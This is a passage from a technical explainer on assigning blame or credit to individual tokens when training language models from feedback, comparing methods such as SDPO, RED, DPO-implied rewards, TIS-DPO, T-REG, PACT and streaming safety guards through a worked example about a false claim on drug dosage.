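Accuracy also depended on the kind of feedback. In shorter training runs, the environment's output alone gave 39.9% accuracy, a successful answer alone gave 42.6%, and the two together gave 48.3%. Adding the model's original attempt to the teacher's prompt reduced this to 44.5%, because it biased the teacher towards that attempt. The teacher's fresh answers produced the same output as the original attempt 30% of the time when the prompt included that attempt, compared with 10% when it did not.

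*MulFeRL* (2026) reimplemented SDPO as a baseline with written feedback from GPT-4o, and this version did include the original answer in the teacher's context. A comment such as "The answer agrees with the user too quickly" may be hard to use without the answer it refers to, so the best prompt for the teacher probably depends on the feedback.

Self-distillation also needs a model that can use the feedback. SDPO's lead over GRPO was small for the smaller Qwen3 models, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on the older Qwen2.5-1.5B. Combining the two methods' advantages, weighted 0.9 for GRPO and 0.1 for SDPO, helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the 8-billion-parameter one.

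Training the teacher along with the student can also make training unstable. When the teacher copied every change in the student, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down. Accuracy reached 48.8% with a frozen teacher and 50.6% with a teacher held close to its starting point.

### One-sided and two-sided scores

SDPO compares the model's probabilities with and without feedback. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, call this a one-sided score. A two-sided score compares two pieces of added text, one helpful and one misleading:

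one-sided score = log p(token | helpful text) − log p(token | no added text)

two-sided score = log p(token | helpful text) − log p(token | misleading text)

Every context here includes the question and the earlier tokens. CUT's rule is also two-sided. Its two texts are criticism and praise, and its threshold is log λ.

The invented numbers for CUT show what the second text adds. "Doubling" had a probability of 0.50 with no judgment, 0.30 under criticism and 0.25 under praise. Comparing criticism with no judgment gives log(0.30 ÷ 0.50) = −0.51, but most of that change comes from having any judgment in the prompt rather than from criticism of the word itself, since praise lowers the probability even further. Comparing criticism with praise gives only log(0.30 ÷ 0.25) = 0.18.

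The one-sided comparison also misses both harmful words, which only the comparison with praise reveals. "Yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "safe" has a probability of 0.70, with or without the criticism, because the model was already likely to make the mistake.

Comparison with a second text removes only the effects that both texts share. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on mathematics, a judge model wrote a helpful explanation and a plausible wrong one for each answer. The helpful explanation hid some of the numbers and often included formatting advice, while the wrong one stated its numbers outright. Such differences can affect the score even when they are irrelevant to whether a token is correct.

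### When the score ranks tokens by action value

Contrast scores look like a reasonable way to assign blame because, under one condition, a ratio of this form ranks tokens by their action value. Nguyen and colleagues take this result from earlier work on hindsight credit assignment, which starts from a known outcome and assigns credit to the choices that led to it.

Let s be the question and the text so far, and let v be a possible next token. Imagine all the answers the model might write from s, divided into good and bad. Bayes' rule gives the frequency of v in each group:

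P(v | s, good) = P(good | s, v) × P(v | s) ÷ P(good | s)

P(v | s, bad) = P(bad | s, v) × P(v | s) ÷ P(bad | s)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(v | s). If a good answer scores 1 and a bad one 0, and the model finishes the answer in its usual way, P(good | s, v) is the action value Q and P(good | s) is V. Taking logarithms then gives

log [ P(v | s, good) ÷ P(v | s, bad) ] = log [ Q ÷ (1 − Q) ] − log [ V ÷ (1 − V) ]

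The last term is the same for every candidate at that position, and the term before it rises with Q. The log-ratio therefore ranks the candidates by action value, and it is negative whenever the token's advantage is negative.

For the careless model in the dose example, "Yes" had a Q of 0.10 and a V of 0.44. If the model opens with "Yes" 60% of the time, about 14% of its good answers and 96% of its bad ones begin that way. The log-ratio of these two shares is −1.96, which agrees with the formula.

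The order holds only among alternatives at the same position. For "safe", Q was 0.02 and V was 0.08, which gives a log-ratio of −1.45. By these scores, "Yes" looks about 1.3 times as harmful as "safe", but its advantage was almost six times as large (−0.34 against −0.06). The identity also requires tokens that can occur in both groups. The full stop's advantage was only −0.02, but its Q was 0, meaning no good answer contains it at that point, so its log-ratio is minus infinity.

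The more serious limitation is that CUT and SDPO use pieces of text instead of groups of good and bad answers. The identity carries over only if the model's probabilities after the two texts match the token frequencies in its good and bad answers. Nguyen and colleagues express this condition by requiring both sets of probabilities to come from one joint distribution over answers and outcomes. Free-form feedback may not meet this condition. For example, a helpful comment that mentions a pharmacist may make the word "pharmacist" more likely, even if answers without it are just as good. Whether a score tracks success therefore has to be tested, and in one of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

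Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, derive a related identity for the one-sided score. They let the feedback z be any text, and assume that the model's probabilities with and without z belong to one joint distribution over answers and feedback. The score then becomes

log P(z | s, v) − log P(z | s)

This is how much more predictable the token makes the feedback. Summing this over an answer cancels the intermediate terms and leaves log [ P(z | question, answer) ÷ P(z | question) ], the pointwise mutual information between the answer and the feedback. Shen and colleagues describe their assumption of posterior compatibility as a modelling interpretation that training does not guarantee.

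If z is a criticism, the assumption implies that SDPO would reinforce the false claim about the dose, because the claim makes the criticism more predictable and so its tokens would get positive scores. In practice, SDPO's prompt tells the model to solve the question correctly, so the model treats the criticism as advice rather than as a consequence of a bad answer.

The interpretation suits CUT better, because CUT has the model write an answer that deserves the judgment. Applying the identity to both of CUT's contexts turns the log-ratio into the change in the odds of receiving the criticism instead of the praise. The log-ratio therefore measures a token's harm by how much the token raises the odds of criticism, which ranks tokens by action value only if those odds rise exactly when the odds of success fall.

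### Scores that ignore the question

A token can make the feedback more predictable for reasons unrelated to the question. In a programming example from Shen and colleagues, the word `import` and the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" got scores about as high as the choice of algorithm. Their correction, called CREDIT, keeps the answer and feedback but swaps in other questions from the training batch:

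corrected score = one-sided score − (w ÷ C) × Σ log p(token | other question, feedback, earlier tokens)

C is the number of other questions and w sets the strength of the correction. Since logarithms of probabilities are negative, subtracting them gives a bonus to tokens that would be unlikely after another question. With one other question and w at 0.1, a comma with a probability of 0.94 gains almost nothing, and a word with a probability of 0.01 gains 0.46.

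In the programming example, removing the whole generic part left high scores for words such as "swap" and "contiguous", which fit the problem, and a negative score for "median", which belonged to the wrong algorithm. Training used the milder setting, with w at 0.1 and one other question. CREDIT had the best overall results on coding, science and tool-use tests. Its gains were clearest on OLMo-3-7B, the weaker of the two models, and results changed little where SDPO was already strong.

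The correction measures whether a token is specific to the question, not whether it is right, so "doubling" and "safe" could both gain from it in the dose answer. At w = 0.1 the bonus is usually too small to outweigh a strongly negative score, but it would not help to find the fault.

### Keeping the verdict and choosing the tokens

SDPO trains the model to match the teacher and has no separate term for the verdict. Other methods use the contrast to modify a penalty or reward set by the verdict. Nguyen and colleagues' survey of this work includes OPPO, which adds up log-ratios along an answer to estimate how its chance of success changes. RLCSD combines a two-sided score with the reward for a correct final result.

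Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GEAR*, use the contrast to adjust the advantages from GRPO. Their teacher's prompt contains the correct solution. For each token, they subtract the log-probability under the teacher from the log-probability under the student, then rescale the results within the answer to run from 0 to 1. A high value k means the token fits the correct solution poorly. The weight on the token's advantage is

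weight = 0.9 + 0.2 × k, if the answer failed

weight = 1.1 − 0.2 × k, if it succeeded

If "Yes" has a k of 1 and the comma has a k of 0, the dose answer's advantage of −1.73 becomes −1.90 for "Yes" and −1.56 for the comma. Every token's advantage keeps the same sign as the whole answer's, so a mistaken contrast can't turn a penalty into a reward.

Li and colleagues noticed that k was often high at words such as "So", "But" and "Therefore", which begin a new step, and then fell while the model continued the faulty reasoning. GEAR therefore starts a segment wherever k exceeds 0.1 and gives every token in it the same weight as the first. The segment ends when the model's uncertainty about the next token exceeds 1.5 times its value at the start. In the dose answer, this could extend the heavier penalty from "Yes" to the rest of the false claim.

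With Qwen3-8B, GEAR scored 53.7% on a test of multi-step tool use, compared with 38.3% for GRPO, a large difference given that GEAR's weights stay within 10% of uniform. Tests of its separate parts suggest that precise location was not the main reason for the gain. On mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B, GRPO reached 67.6% and full GEAR 73.9%, but giving each token its own weight without segments reached only 68.3%. Tripling the range of the weights reduced accuracy to 72.4%.

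Another way to use the contrast is to train the student to match the teacher at only some positions. Liang, Zhang and Gao (2026), in *Learning What to Distill*, rank positions by

h + d − h × d

Here h is the model's uncertainty and d is the divergence between student and teacher, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The result is high if either is high. A smooth threshold gives more weight to roughly the top half of positions and less to the rest, without removing any.

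Compared with training on every position equally, this raised average accuracy on three sets of competition mathematics problems by 0.63 percentage points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 0.58 for a 4-billion one and 0.21 for an 8-billion one. An existing method that uses the same formula but drops the lower half did worse than equal training in all nine comparisons. It also measured the divergence in a different direction, so dropping those positions may not be the cause. The small gains from the smoother selection suggest that choosing among positions adds little once every position has its own target.

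## Dividing a numerical score or a preference among the tokens

Often the feedback includes no written criticism. A reward model may return only a score of −3.0 for "Yes, doubling the dose is safe.", or a labeller may only choose "No, doubling the dose is not safe." over it. Neither judgement identifies the tokens at fault. A reward model can partly identify them by scoring parts of the answer. With preferences, most methods compare the token probabilities of two language models, one more likely to produce good answers and the other more likely to produce bad ones.

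### Crediting each token with a change in score

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a score. A program can apply the same layer at every earlier token, which gives a score for each prefix, meaning the prompt plus the answer up to that point. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, credit each token with the change it makes:

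token reward = R(prompt, answer up to and including the token) − R(prompt, answer before the token)

With invented scores, and 0 for the prompt alone, the dose answer might look like this:

| Token | Score of the prefix ending here | Token reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| , | −0.8 | 0 |
| doubling | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| the | −1.0 | 0 |
| dose | −1.0 | 0 |
| is | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| safe | −3.0 | −1.9 |
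| . | −3.0 | 0 |

The token rewards add up to −3.0. In general, they add up to the score of the whole answer minus the score of the prompt alone, and the prompt's score is the same for every answer to it. RED needs no new training and almost no extra computation, because the reward model already computes its internal state at every token when it scores the whole answer.

RED assigns more blame to "safe" than to "Yes", whereas action value assigned most of the blame to "Yes" for the model that rarely recovers from a bad opening. The two results would match if each prefix score were the average score of the answers the model would go on to write. But the reward model's only input is the text so far, so it gives an opening "Yes" the same score whichever model wrote it.

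The prefix scores themselves can also be wrong. Reward models learn from comparisons between complete answers, so training corrects only the score at the last token. A reward model might give "Yes, doubling the dose is" a low score just because it stops mid-sentence. If this prefix scored −2.5, "is" would get −1.5 and "safe" only −0.5. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who divide the score another way in *SCAR*, warn that scoring incomplete text requires care. Ideally, they write, a fragment's value would be the expected score after the current model had completed it. Estimating that takes many new samples, which RED avoids.

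These errors do not change which policy is best, because RED is a form of reward shaping with the prefix score as the potential. Any division that adds up to the original score, even a random one, also leaves the best policy unchanged, so this property is not evidence that a method has found the harmful tokens.

Dividing the score can still affect how fast a model learns. PPO estimates a token's advantage partly from the rewards that follow soon after it and partly from the forecasts of its second network. If the only reward comes at the end, those forecasts have to become accurate before early tokens get useful credit. If a penalty is placed on the harmful word itself, PPO can use it before the forecasts are accurate.

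Li and colleagues compared RED with ordinary PPO, which puts the whole score on the last token. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on Nectar, a set of questions with ranked answers. The average reward on test questions was 1.455 with PPO and 3.475 with RED. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's 33.5% of the time after PPO and 59.5% after RED. The differences were smaller for the newer Qwen2.5-7B, with an average reward of 4.155 after PPO and 4.504 after RED, and GPT-4 preferring the trained model's answer 28.5% and 33.5% of the time. In a summarisation test with LLaMA3-8B, the reward was slightly higher with RED (1.883 with PPO, 1.986 with RED), but GPT-4's preference for the trained model was not (79.0% with PPO, 78.5% with RED).

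Li and colleagues also tested how much the accuracy of the division matters. They added random noise to the token rewards, with as large a spread as the rewards had, and adjusted the last token to keep the total unchanged. RED still did better than training with the whole score on the last token. So either a rough indication of the right tokens is enough, or much of the benefit comes from giving the model some reward before the last token. Comparing RED with an even division of the score would help decide between these explanations, but their main results do not include that comparison.

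RED gave mixed results in safety training. Li and colleagues applied it to two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harm. With LLaMA3-8B and PPO, when the two rewards were combined in fixed proportions, the share of safe answers rose from 58.2% to 65.3%. With the older LLaMA and RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer with the average of the others to the same prompt, the share fell from 44.2% to 37.0%, while the helpfulness score rose from 1.326 to 2.270. RED did not change the balance between the two goals, so it may simply have increased helpfulness at the expense of safety.

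### Using the reward model's attention

When a language model computes its state at the last token, a mechanism called attention gives every earlier token a weight for how much it contributes. In 2024 Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used these weights to divide the score:

token reward = attention weight of the token × score of the whole answer

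Attention Based Credit (ABC) takes the attention weights from the reward model's last layer, averages them over that layer's heads and rescales them to add up to 1 over the answer. If "safe" had a weight of 0.35 and "Yes" one of 0.25, a score of −3.0 would give them −1.05 and −0.75, and the other six tokens would share the remaining −1.20. The reward model computes the weights anyway, so the method adds almost no computation. Like RED, it is easiest to use when the reward model and the model in training split text into the same tokens.

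Attention weights are never negative, so every token reward has the same sign as the score. If the answer "High doses can damage the liver, but doubling yours is safe" received a negative score, the true warning about the liver would get a penalty too, and a large one if its attention weights were large. RED could give the warning a positive reward. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of attention weights. Cao and colleagues add that attention was not designed to measure how much a token affects the result, and that attention in the last layer does not capture what the earlier layers compute.

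Chan and colleagues included the even division that is missing from the main RED results. The figures are average rewards during training with PPO:

| Task and model | Whole score on the last token | Even division | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries, GPT-J | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue, OpenLLaMA | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In dialogue, the task closest to the dose example, an even division achieved 0.66 of the 0.77-point gain without information about which tokens mattered. Attention made a clear difference only in the film reviews. There the researchers also tested longer reviews, and ordinary PPO became unstable as length increased, while training with either kind of division stayed stable. An automatic judge preferred the dialogue model trained with attention to the one trained with ordinary PPO 69% of the time, but the researchers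 did not report a similar comparison with the model trained on the evenly divided score.

Later results with attention were worse. In the Nectar experiment with LLaMA, Li and colleagues measured a reward of −0.428, compared with 1.455 for ordinary PPO. They suggest that the attention weights did not accurately reflect what determined the reward model's score.

### Leaving parts of the answer out

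Another way to measure how much a word matters is to remove it and score the answer again. This can mislead when a word's effect depends on the other words. If the false claim is clear without "Yes", removing "Yes" may barely change the score, even though "Yes" would have mattered in an answer with a vaguer ending.

Game theory has a standard solution, the Shapley value, which divides the winnings of a team among its members. It adds the members one at a time, records how much the total changes when each one joins, and averages the result over every possible order. Cao and colleagues treat the pieces of an answer as the members and the reward model's score as the winnings:

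value of piece i = Σ over sets S without i, of [ |S|! × (N − |S| − 1)! ÷ N! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

N is the number of pieces, |S| is the number of pieces in S, and v(S) is the score of the answer when only the pieces in S are present and blanks fill the other positions. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the pieces in S come before i.

Suppose only "Yes" and "safe" are treated as pieces, the other words stay in place, and the reward model gives 0 with both words blank, −1.1 with only "Yes", −2.6 with only "safe" and −3.0 with both. "Yes" lowers the score by 1.1 if it is added first and by 0.4 if it is added second, so its value is the average, −0.75. "Safe" lowers the score by 2.6 if it is added first and by 1.9 if it is added second, so its value is −2.25. The two values add up to −3.0. RED would use only the order in which the model wrote the words,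 which gives −1.1 for "Yes" and −1.9 for "safe".

The main difficulty is the amount of computation, because an answer of N tokens has 2^N sets to score. Eight tokens need 256 scores and 30 tokens need more than a billion. SCAR therefore uses single tokens only for very short answers. In longer ones the pieces are phrases, which a grammatical parser identifies, or whole sentences, and each piece gets its reward at its last token. SCAR also arranges the pieces in a hierarchy and adds or removes other groups as blocks (an approximation known as the Owen value), which further reduces the number of combinations. With whole sentences as pieces, the method cannot score "Yes" and "safe" separately in the dose answer.

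Cao and colleagues tested SCAR on controlling sentiment, summarising and following instructions. They report faster learning and a higher final reward than with ordinary training or ABC. However, SCAR makes the problem of incomplete text worse, because a prefix is at least the beginning of a normal answer, while text such as "Yes, ___ the dose ___ safe" is unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

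### The token scores inside DPO

A preference between two answers has no score to divide, but a model trained with DPO contains token scores of its own. To see why, start from the usual aim of training on preferences, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from the reference model. For single tokens this means maximising

Σ [ reward of the token − β × log( π(token) ÷ π_ref(token) ) ]

π is the probability under the model in training and π_ref is the probability under the reference model. Let V\* be the best expected total still available before a token, after subtracting the penalties, and let Q\* be the same quantity once the model has written the token. The best policy is then

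π\*(token) = π_ref(token) × exp[ (Q\* − V\*) ÷ β ]

Taking logarithms gives

β × log[ π\*(token) ÷ π_ref(token) ] = Q\* − V\*

The left side requires only two probabilities, and the right side is the token's advantage under the best policy. Summing the advantages over an answer cancels the intermediate values and leaves the answer's total reward minus V\* for the prompt. V\* for the prompt is the same for both answers in a pair, so the sums are enough to predict which answer people prefer. DPO adjusts the model until its sums match the preferences, and each token's log-ratio is then its implied score. *From r to Q\** (2024) worked out this reading of DPO and proves that each way of assigning rewards to tokens has exactly one matching Q\*.

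If DPO with β at 0.1 lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.60 to 0.20, that token's score would be 0.1 × log(0.20 ÷ 0.60) = −0.11. If it lowered a comma's probability from 0.90 to 0.89, the comma would score −0.001. After DPO training, scoring an existing answer takes one pass through each of the two models.

Even a perfectly trained DPO model would not reproduce the advantages from the earlier table, because those described the current model. Suppose a good answer earns 1 and a bad one 0, and let p be the reference model's chance of ending with a good answer from a given point. Then

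V\* = β × log( 1 − p + p × exp(1 ÷ β) )

For the model that rarely recovers from "Yes", the earlier table gives p at each point. With β at 0.1, the scores are −0.15 for "Yes", −0.02 for "doubling", −0.14 for "safe" and −0.61 for the full stop. Two thirds of the blame falls on the full stop because it ends the 2% chance of success that remains after "safe". The best policy would use even that small chance, for example by continuing "safe only if your doctor agrees". These scores correctly measure harm for the best policy, but a fact-checker would be unlikely to accept them.

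Real DPO models fall well short of this ideal. DPO starts by giving every token in an answer the same factor, and it usually trains on only a few answers to each prompt. Differences between token scores then depend on how training on other answers carries over. According to *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), this carry-over depends partly on whether the answers use the same tokens. Lowering the score of "safe" in the dose answer could therefore also lower its score in a correct answer.

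*T-REG* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows three examples in which the token scores implied by DPO have the wrong sign or none. In one, the prompt asked for a capital only at the start, but the model answered entirely in capitals, and DPO gave this a positive score. In another, the correct answer was "one dog", and DPO gave a positive score to an incorrect answer. Three selected examples do not establish an error rate, and Zhou and colleagues say they know of no benchmark that could measure one.

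*DPO Meets PPO* (2024) introduces Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), which uses the implied scores as rewards. RTO takes two training runs. The first trains a DPO model on the preferences, and the second uses PPO to train the final model on newly sampled answers, with the DPO model providing a reward for each token. These rewards add up to the DPO model's score for the whole answer, so if that model scores the wrong answer higher, dividing the score differently among the tokens can't correct the error.

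Zhou and colleagues reimplemented RTO and compared it with DPO on two benchmarks where a judge model compares answers with those of GPT-4 models. On Arena-Hard, which has difficult questions, Llama-3-8B won 37.6% of comparisons when trained with RTO and 35.9% with DPO. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 63.1% and 58.6%. On the more general AlpacaEval 2, win rates corrected for answer length were higher with RTO than with DPO for Llama (49.2% to 47.0%) but lower for Gemma (67.6% to 68.9%). Selective preference optimization (SePO), which trains only on the tokens with the most extreme DPO scores, reached 33.1% on Arena-Hard with Llama, below DPO. The Gemma model trained with SePO stopped producing sensible text. Using the scores to discard tokens seems riskier than using them as rewards.

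### Weighting tokens with two contrasting models

DPO compares a trained model with its starting point. *TIS-DPO* compares two models that differ more, a "good" one, π⁺, and a "bad" one, π⁻, and uses the result to weight the tokens in a further round of DPO:

c = log[ π⁺(token) ÷ π⁻(token) ], limited to between −0.5 and 1.5

weight = exp(c) in the preferred answer, and exp(−c) in the rejected one

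These weights are based on the idea that DPO would work best on data where every token in an answer had the same expected reward. The method treats real data as a distorted sample of such data and uses the weights to correct the distortion, a technique called importance sampling. Limiting c prevents a few extreme weights from dominating.

Suppose π⁺ gives "safe" a probability of 0.20 and π⁻ gives it 0.80. The logarithm of the ratio is −1.39, which is limited to −0.5, giving a weight of 1.65. A comma with equal probabilities under both models has a weight of 1. At the first step of training, "safe" would then have a coefficient of −0.082 and the comma −0.05. Because of the limit, no token in a rejected answer can get more than 1.65 times the penalty of a neutral one. The penalty can be reduced by a larger factor for tokens that belong in good answers, since their weight can fall to 0.22.

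There are three ways to obtain the contrasting models. The cheapest uses one model with two instructions, to be a harmless or a harmful assistant. Alternatively, one can fine-tune one copy on the preferred answers and another on the rejected ones, or train one copy with DPO and another with DPO on reversed preferences. For LLaMA2-7B, the shares of answers to harmful prompts that the classifier Llama Guard judged safe were:

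| Source of the weights | Trained on PKU-SafeRLHF | Trained on Anthropic-HH |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary DPO) | 74.4% | 56.7% |
| Two instructions | 75.9% | 55.9% |
| Two fine-tuned models | 89.6% | 81.4% |
| DPO and reversed DPO | 96.7% | 92.6% |

Helpfulness scores stayed about the same or rose slightly. Training two extra models about triples the computation per epoch, but three epochs of ordinary DPO reached only 79.8% on the first dataset, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain.

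With LLaMA2-7B, all eight automatic scores for the version with two instructions are identical to those of TDPO, another method in the comparison, so one set may be a copying error. With Mistral-7B the scores differ, and the two instructions did slightly worse than ordinary DPO (80.1% against 81.2% on the first dataset). *TIS-DPO* attributes the weakness to answers that the model would not have written itself. When the same model generated the training answers, the two instructions gave 68.3%, compared with 49.8% for DPO and 81.3% for the version with two DPO models.

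Replacing the weights with a constant 1 lowered the safe share from 96.7% to 74.9%, so the weights clearly matter, but whether their positions matter is less clear. Random weights gave a safe share of only 21%, but they were drawn from the range −0.5 to 1.5. If that range applies to the weights themselves, about a quarter were negative and trained the model in the wrong direction. Shuffling the real weights within each answer would have been a better test, because it changes only their positions and keeps their sizes. The paper's illustrations do show high weights on dangerous content in rejected answers, along with some noise.

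### Scoring tokens with a better and a worse rewrite

T-REG gets its contrast from one model without extra training. The prompt contains the question and the original answer, and asks the model to rewrite the answer. In one version the rewrite should be better, meaning more helpful, correct, coherent and concise, and in the other it should be worse. The model writes neither rewrite. As in the methods based on written feedback, a program only measures how likely the original tokens would be after each prompt:

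token score = σ( log[ p(token | better) ÷ p(token | worse) ] ) − 0.5

This simplifies to p(token | better) ÷ [ p(token | better) + p(token | worse) ] − 0.5, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. If "safe" had a probability of 0.10 in a better rewrite and 0.60 in a worse one, its score would be −0.36. A comma that was equally likely in both would score 0. The method needs only two passes over each answer.

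Zhou and colleagues don't use these scores as the main training signal. They keep the DPO loss and add a term that raises the probability of tokens with positive scores and lowers it for tokens with negative ones:

added loss = −α × w × Σ β × token score × log π(token)

The weight w is the factor σ(r(rejected) − r(preferred)) from DPO, so the added term shrinks as the model learns the preference. Zhou and colleagues tried values of α up to 0.5. Since no token score exceeds 0.5 in size, the added term can change a token's coefficient by at most a quarter, so a wrong score can weaken or strengthen a penalty but can't reverse it. At the first step, the coefficient for "Safe" would be −0.059 instead of −0.05.

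With Llama-3-8B, T-REG raised DPO's length-corrected result on AlpacaEval 2 from 47.0% to 50.8% and its result on Arena-Hard from 35.9% to 40.3%. The gains with Gemma-2-9B were smaller, at 1.4 and 1.6 percentage points. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the token scores from rewriting with those implied by DPO, Llama reached 49.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and 36.9% on Arena-Hard. The source of the token scores therefore mattered mainly on Arena-Hard, which has the harder questions.

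The preference doesn't affect the token scores in T-REG, which reflect what the model has already learned about better and worse answers. If it has learned that a double dose is safe, it may assign "safe" a high probability in the better rewrite and so reward the error, while the DPO part of the loss penalises the whole answer. The instruction to make a rewrite worse also covers verbosity and incoherence, so a harmless but wordy phrase can get a lower score than a short, dangerous one.

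### Finding the words that support safety

Developers often have an aligned model and the base model it came from, even when they have no preferences or scores for particular answers. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, describe a method called PACT that compares the two. The aligned model answers a set of harmful questions, and at each position a program subtracts the base model's probability from the aligned model's for every token in the vocabulary:

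score(token) = average of [ p_aligned(token) − p_base(token) ] over all questions and positions

PACT keeps the 50 tokens with the highest averages. With Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version, the top ten included "I", "'m", "cannot", "but" and the comma.

To test these tokens, Wang and colleagues changed the base model's logits, the raw values that it converts into probabilities. On a set of harmful prompts, attacks originally succeeded 33.5% of the time. Adding 5 to the logits of the 50 tokens reduced this to 0.5%, while adding 5 to those of 50 random tokens resulted in 35.0%. Banning the selected tokens raised the success rate to 41.5%. The drop to 0.5% is large, but adding 5 to a logit multiplies a token's odds by about 148, which probably makes the model refuse very often. The ban is a more natural test of whether the model depends on these words, and more than half of the attacks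 still failed when the words were banned.

PACT uses the list to preserve the model's safety while a developer trains it for another task. A penalty keeps the new model's probabilities for the 50 tokens close to the aligned model's, with more weight on higher-scoring tokens, and leaves other tokens largely unconstrained. In tests with up to 10% harmful training data, attacks succeeded 5.75% to 9.27% of the time on one benchmark and 13.5% to 29.5% on another, and task accuracy was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning.

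The method is limited for locating harm because it gives a token the same score wherever it appears and is designed to find words that support refusals. It would therefore not identify "safe" in the dose answer.

### Choosing a method for the feedback

If the feedback is a score from a reward model and its internal states are available, RED is the natural starting point. It takes little computation, and it can penalise one token and reward another in the same answer. Dividing the score equally among the tokens takes even less and should be the baseline. If the reward model is available only through a service that returns a score, a program can still submit each prefix separately, or use SCAR on phrases or sentences. If the feedback is human ratings, nobody has rated the prefixes, so developers would first have to train a reward model on the ratings.

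None of these methods works well when the only score is whether a program passes its tests. An unfinished program fails nearly every test, so each prefix would score 0 until the last few tokens, and RED would assign all the credit to those tokens. Li and colleagues themselves expect little improvement on programming and mathematics without specialised data. A better approach is to have the model finish the partial program several times and count how often the results pass, although this takes far more compute.

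For a fixed collection of preferences, TIS-DPO with two trained models has the strongest safety results. T-REG needs less compute and is suitable when the model can already distinguish better answers from worse ones. RTO, or RED with a reward model trained on the preferences, is a better fit when training will sample new answers. No published comparison covered here tests all four methods on the same data, so the choice depends more on the kind of feedback and the budget than on measured accuracy. PACT has a different purpose, which is to preserve refusals that a model has already learned.

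## Finding where an unsafe answer becomes unsafe

Chat services usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. A safety classifier that runs after the last token can only withdraw text the user may already have read, so several developers have built streaming guards, which score each token's risk as it appears. These guards are designed to interrupt answers, but a developer who wants to penalise harmful tokens could also run one over a bad answer to see where the risk rises.

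To train a guard of this kind, a developer needs to know which tokens are unsafe, but most public safety datasets only label whole answers. The methods below differ mainly in how they derive token labels from answer labels.

### Continuing the answer from every token

The most direct method appears in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team. Qwen3Guard-Stream is a language model with extra layers that classify each token of an answer as safe, controversial or unsafe, where "controversial" means that the verdict depends on the context or the safety policy. For each training answer with an unsafe or controversial label, the team looks for the token where the trouble starts:

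1. Cut the answer after each token, which gives the prefixes "Yes", "Yes,", "Yes, doubling" and so on.
2. Have several different language models continue each prefix to the end, producing a number of complete answers. These continuations are called rollouts.
3. Classify each complete answer with Qwen3Guard-Gen, a guard that reads whole answers. Flag the prefix if at least 85% of its rollouts are unsafe or controversial.
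4. Show each flagged prefix to a large language model and ask whether the text is unsafe as it stands, without guessing what comes next.
5. Find the first token at which both tests give an unsafe result. Give that token and all later ones the answer's label, and treat all earlier ones as safe.

The team chose 85% because it agreed well with human annotations in pilot experiments.

Suppose that 30% of rollouts from the dose question alone are unsafe, rising to 90% after "Yes" and 100% after "safe". The result would be:

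| Token | Unsafe rollouts | Rollout test | Judge's view of the prefix | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 90% | Flagged | Safe | Safe |
| , | 90% | Flagged | Safe | Safe |
| doubling | 90% | Flagged | Safe | Safe |
| the | 90% | Flagged | Safe | Safe |
| dose | 90% | Flagged | Safe | Safe |
| is | 90% | Flagged | Safe | Safe |
| safe | 100% | Flagged | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| . | 100% | Flagged | Unsafe | Unsafe |

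The rollouts alone would put the start of the harm at "Yes". The joint rule puts it at "safe", the word a fact-checker would mark, because "Yes, doubling the dose is" contains nothing for the judge to flag.

The judge is needed because the rollout test measures how high the risk is, not how much a token raised it. Some questions lead language models to write harmful text whatever the first word is. If 90% of rollouts from the question alone were unsafe, an answer that opened with a harmless "The" would probably be over the threshold at its first token.

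Subtracting the unsafe rate before a token from the rate after it would also remove the effect of the question. The difference would estimate the token's advantage with the sign reversed, assigning 60 percentage points to "Yes" and 10 to "safe". The Qwen team needed to find when the user first sees something harmful, which this difference does not measure.

The rollouts also correct some of the judge's mistakes. If an answer starts "Some people think that doubling the dose is safe", a judge that sees only those words might label them unsafe. Most rollouts would probably reject the claim, so the unsafe rate would stay below 85% and the prefix would not be flagged.

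The joint rule has two drawbacks for training. It doesn't label "Yes" as harmful, so a penalty based on its labels would do nothing at the position where a different choice would most easily have prevented the error. The rollouts also come from a mixture of models, so they don't show how the model being trained would have finished the answer. A model that usually recovers from "Yes" would get the same labels for the same sentence as one that rarely does.

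Labelling every later token as unsafe makes sense for a filter, which stops the answer at the first unsafe token, but it is much too broad for a penalty. If the dose answer continued with "Check with a pharmacist before you change anything," every word of that good advice would be labelled unsafe. In a 300-token answer that becomes unsafe at token 40, the rule marks 261 tokens. A developer could penalise only the first marked token or its sentence, but the labels do not show where the harmful passage ends or whether a second one follows.

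Producing the labels also takes a lot of computation. With ten rollouts per prefix, a 300-token answer needs 3,000 rollouts and 3,000 classifications, plus the judge's work. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from a security team at the Chinese company Ant Group, criticises the method for this. However, the Qwen team only has to do it for the training data. The finished guard scores a new answer in a single pass, using the text up to each token. To avoid reacting to one stray score, it flags an answer only when it classifies two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial.

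### Learning the location from answer labels

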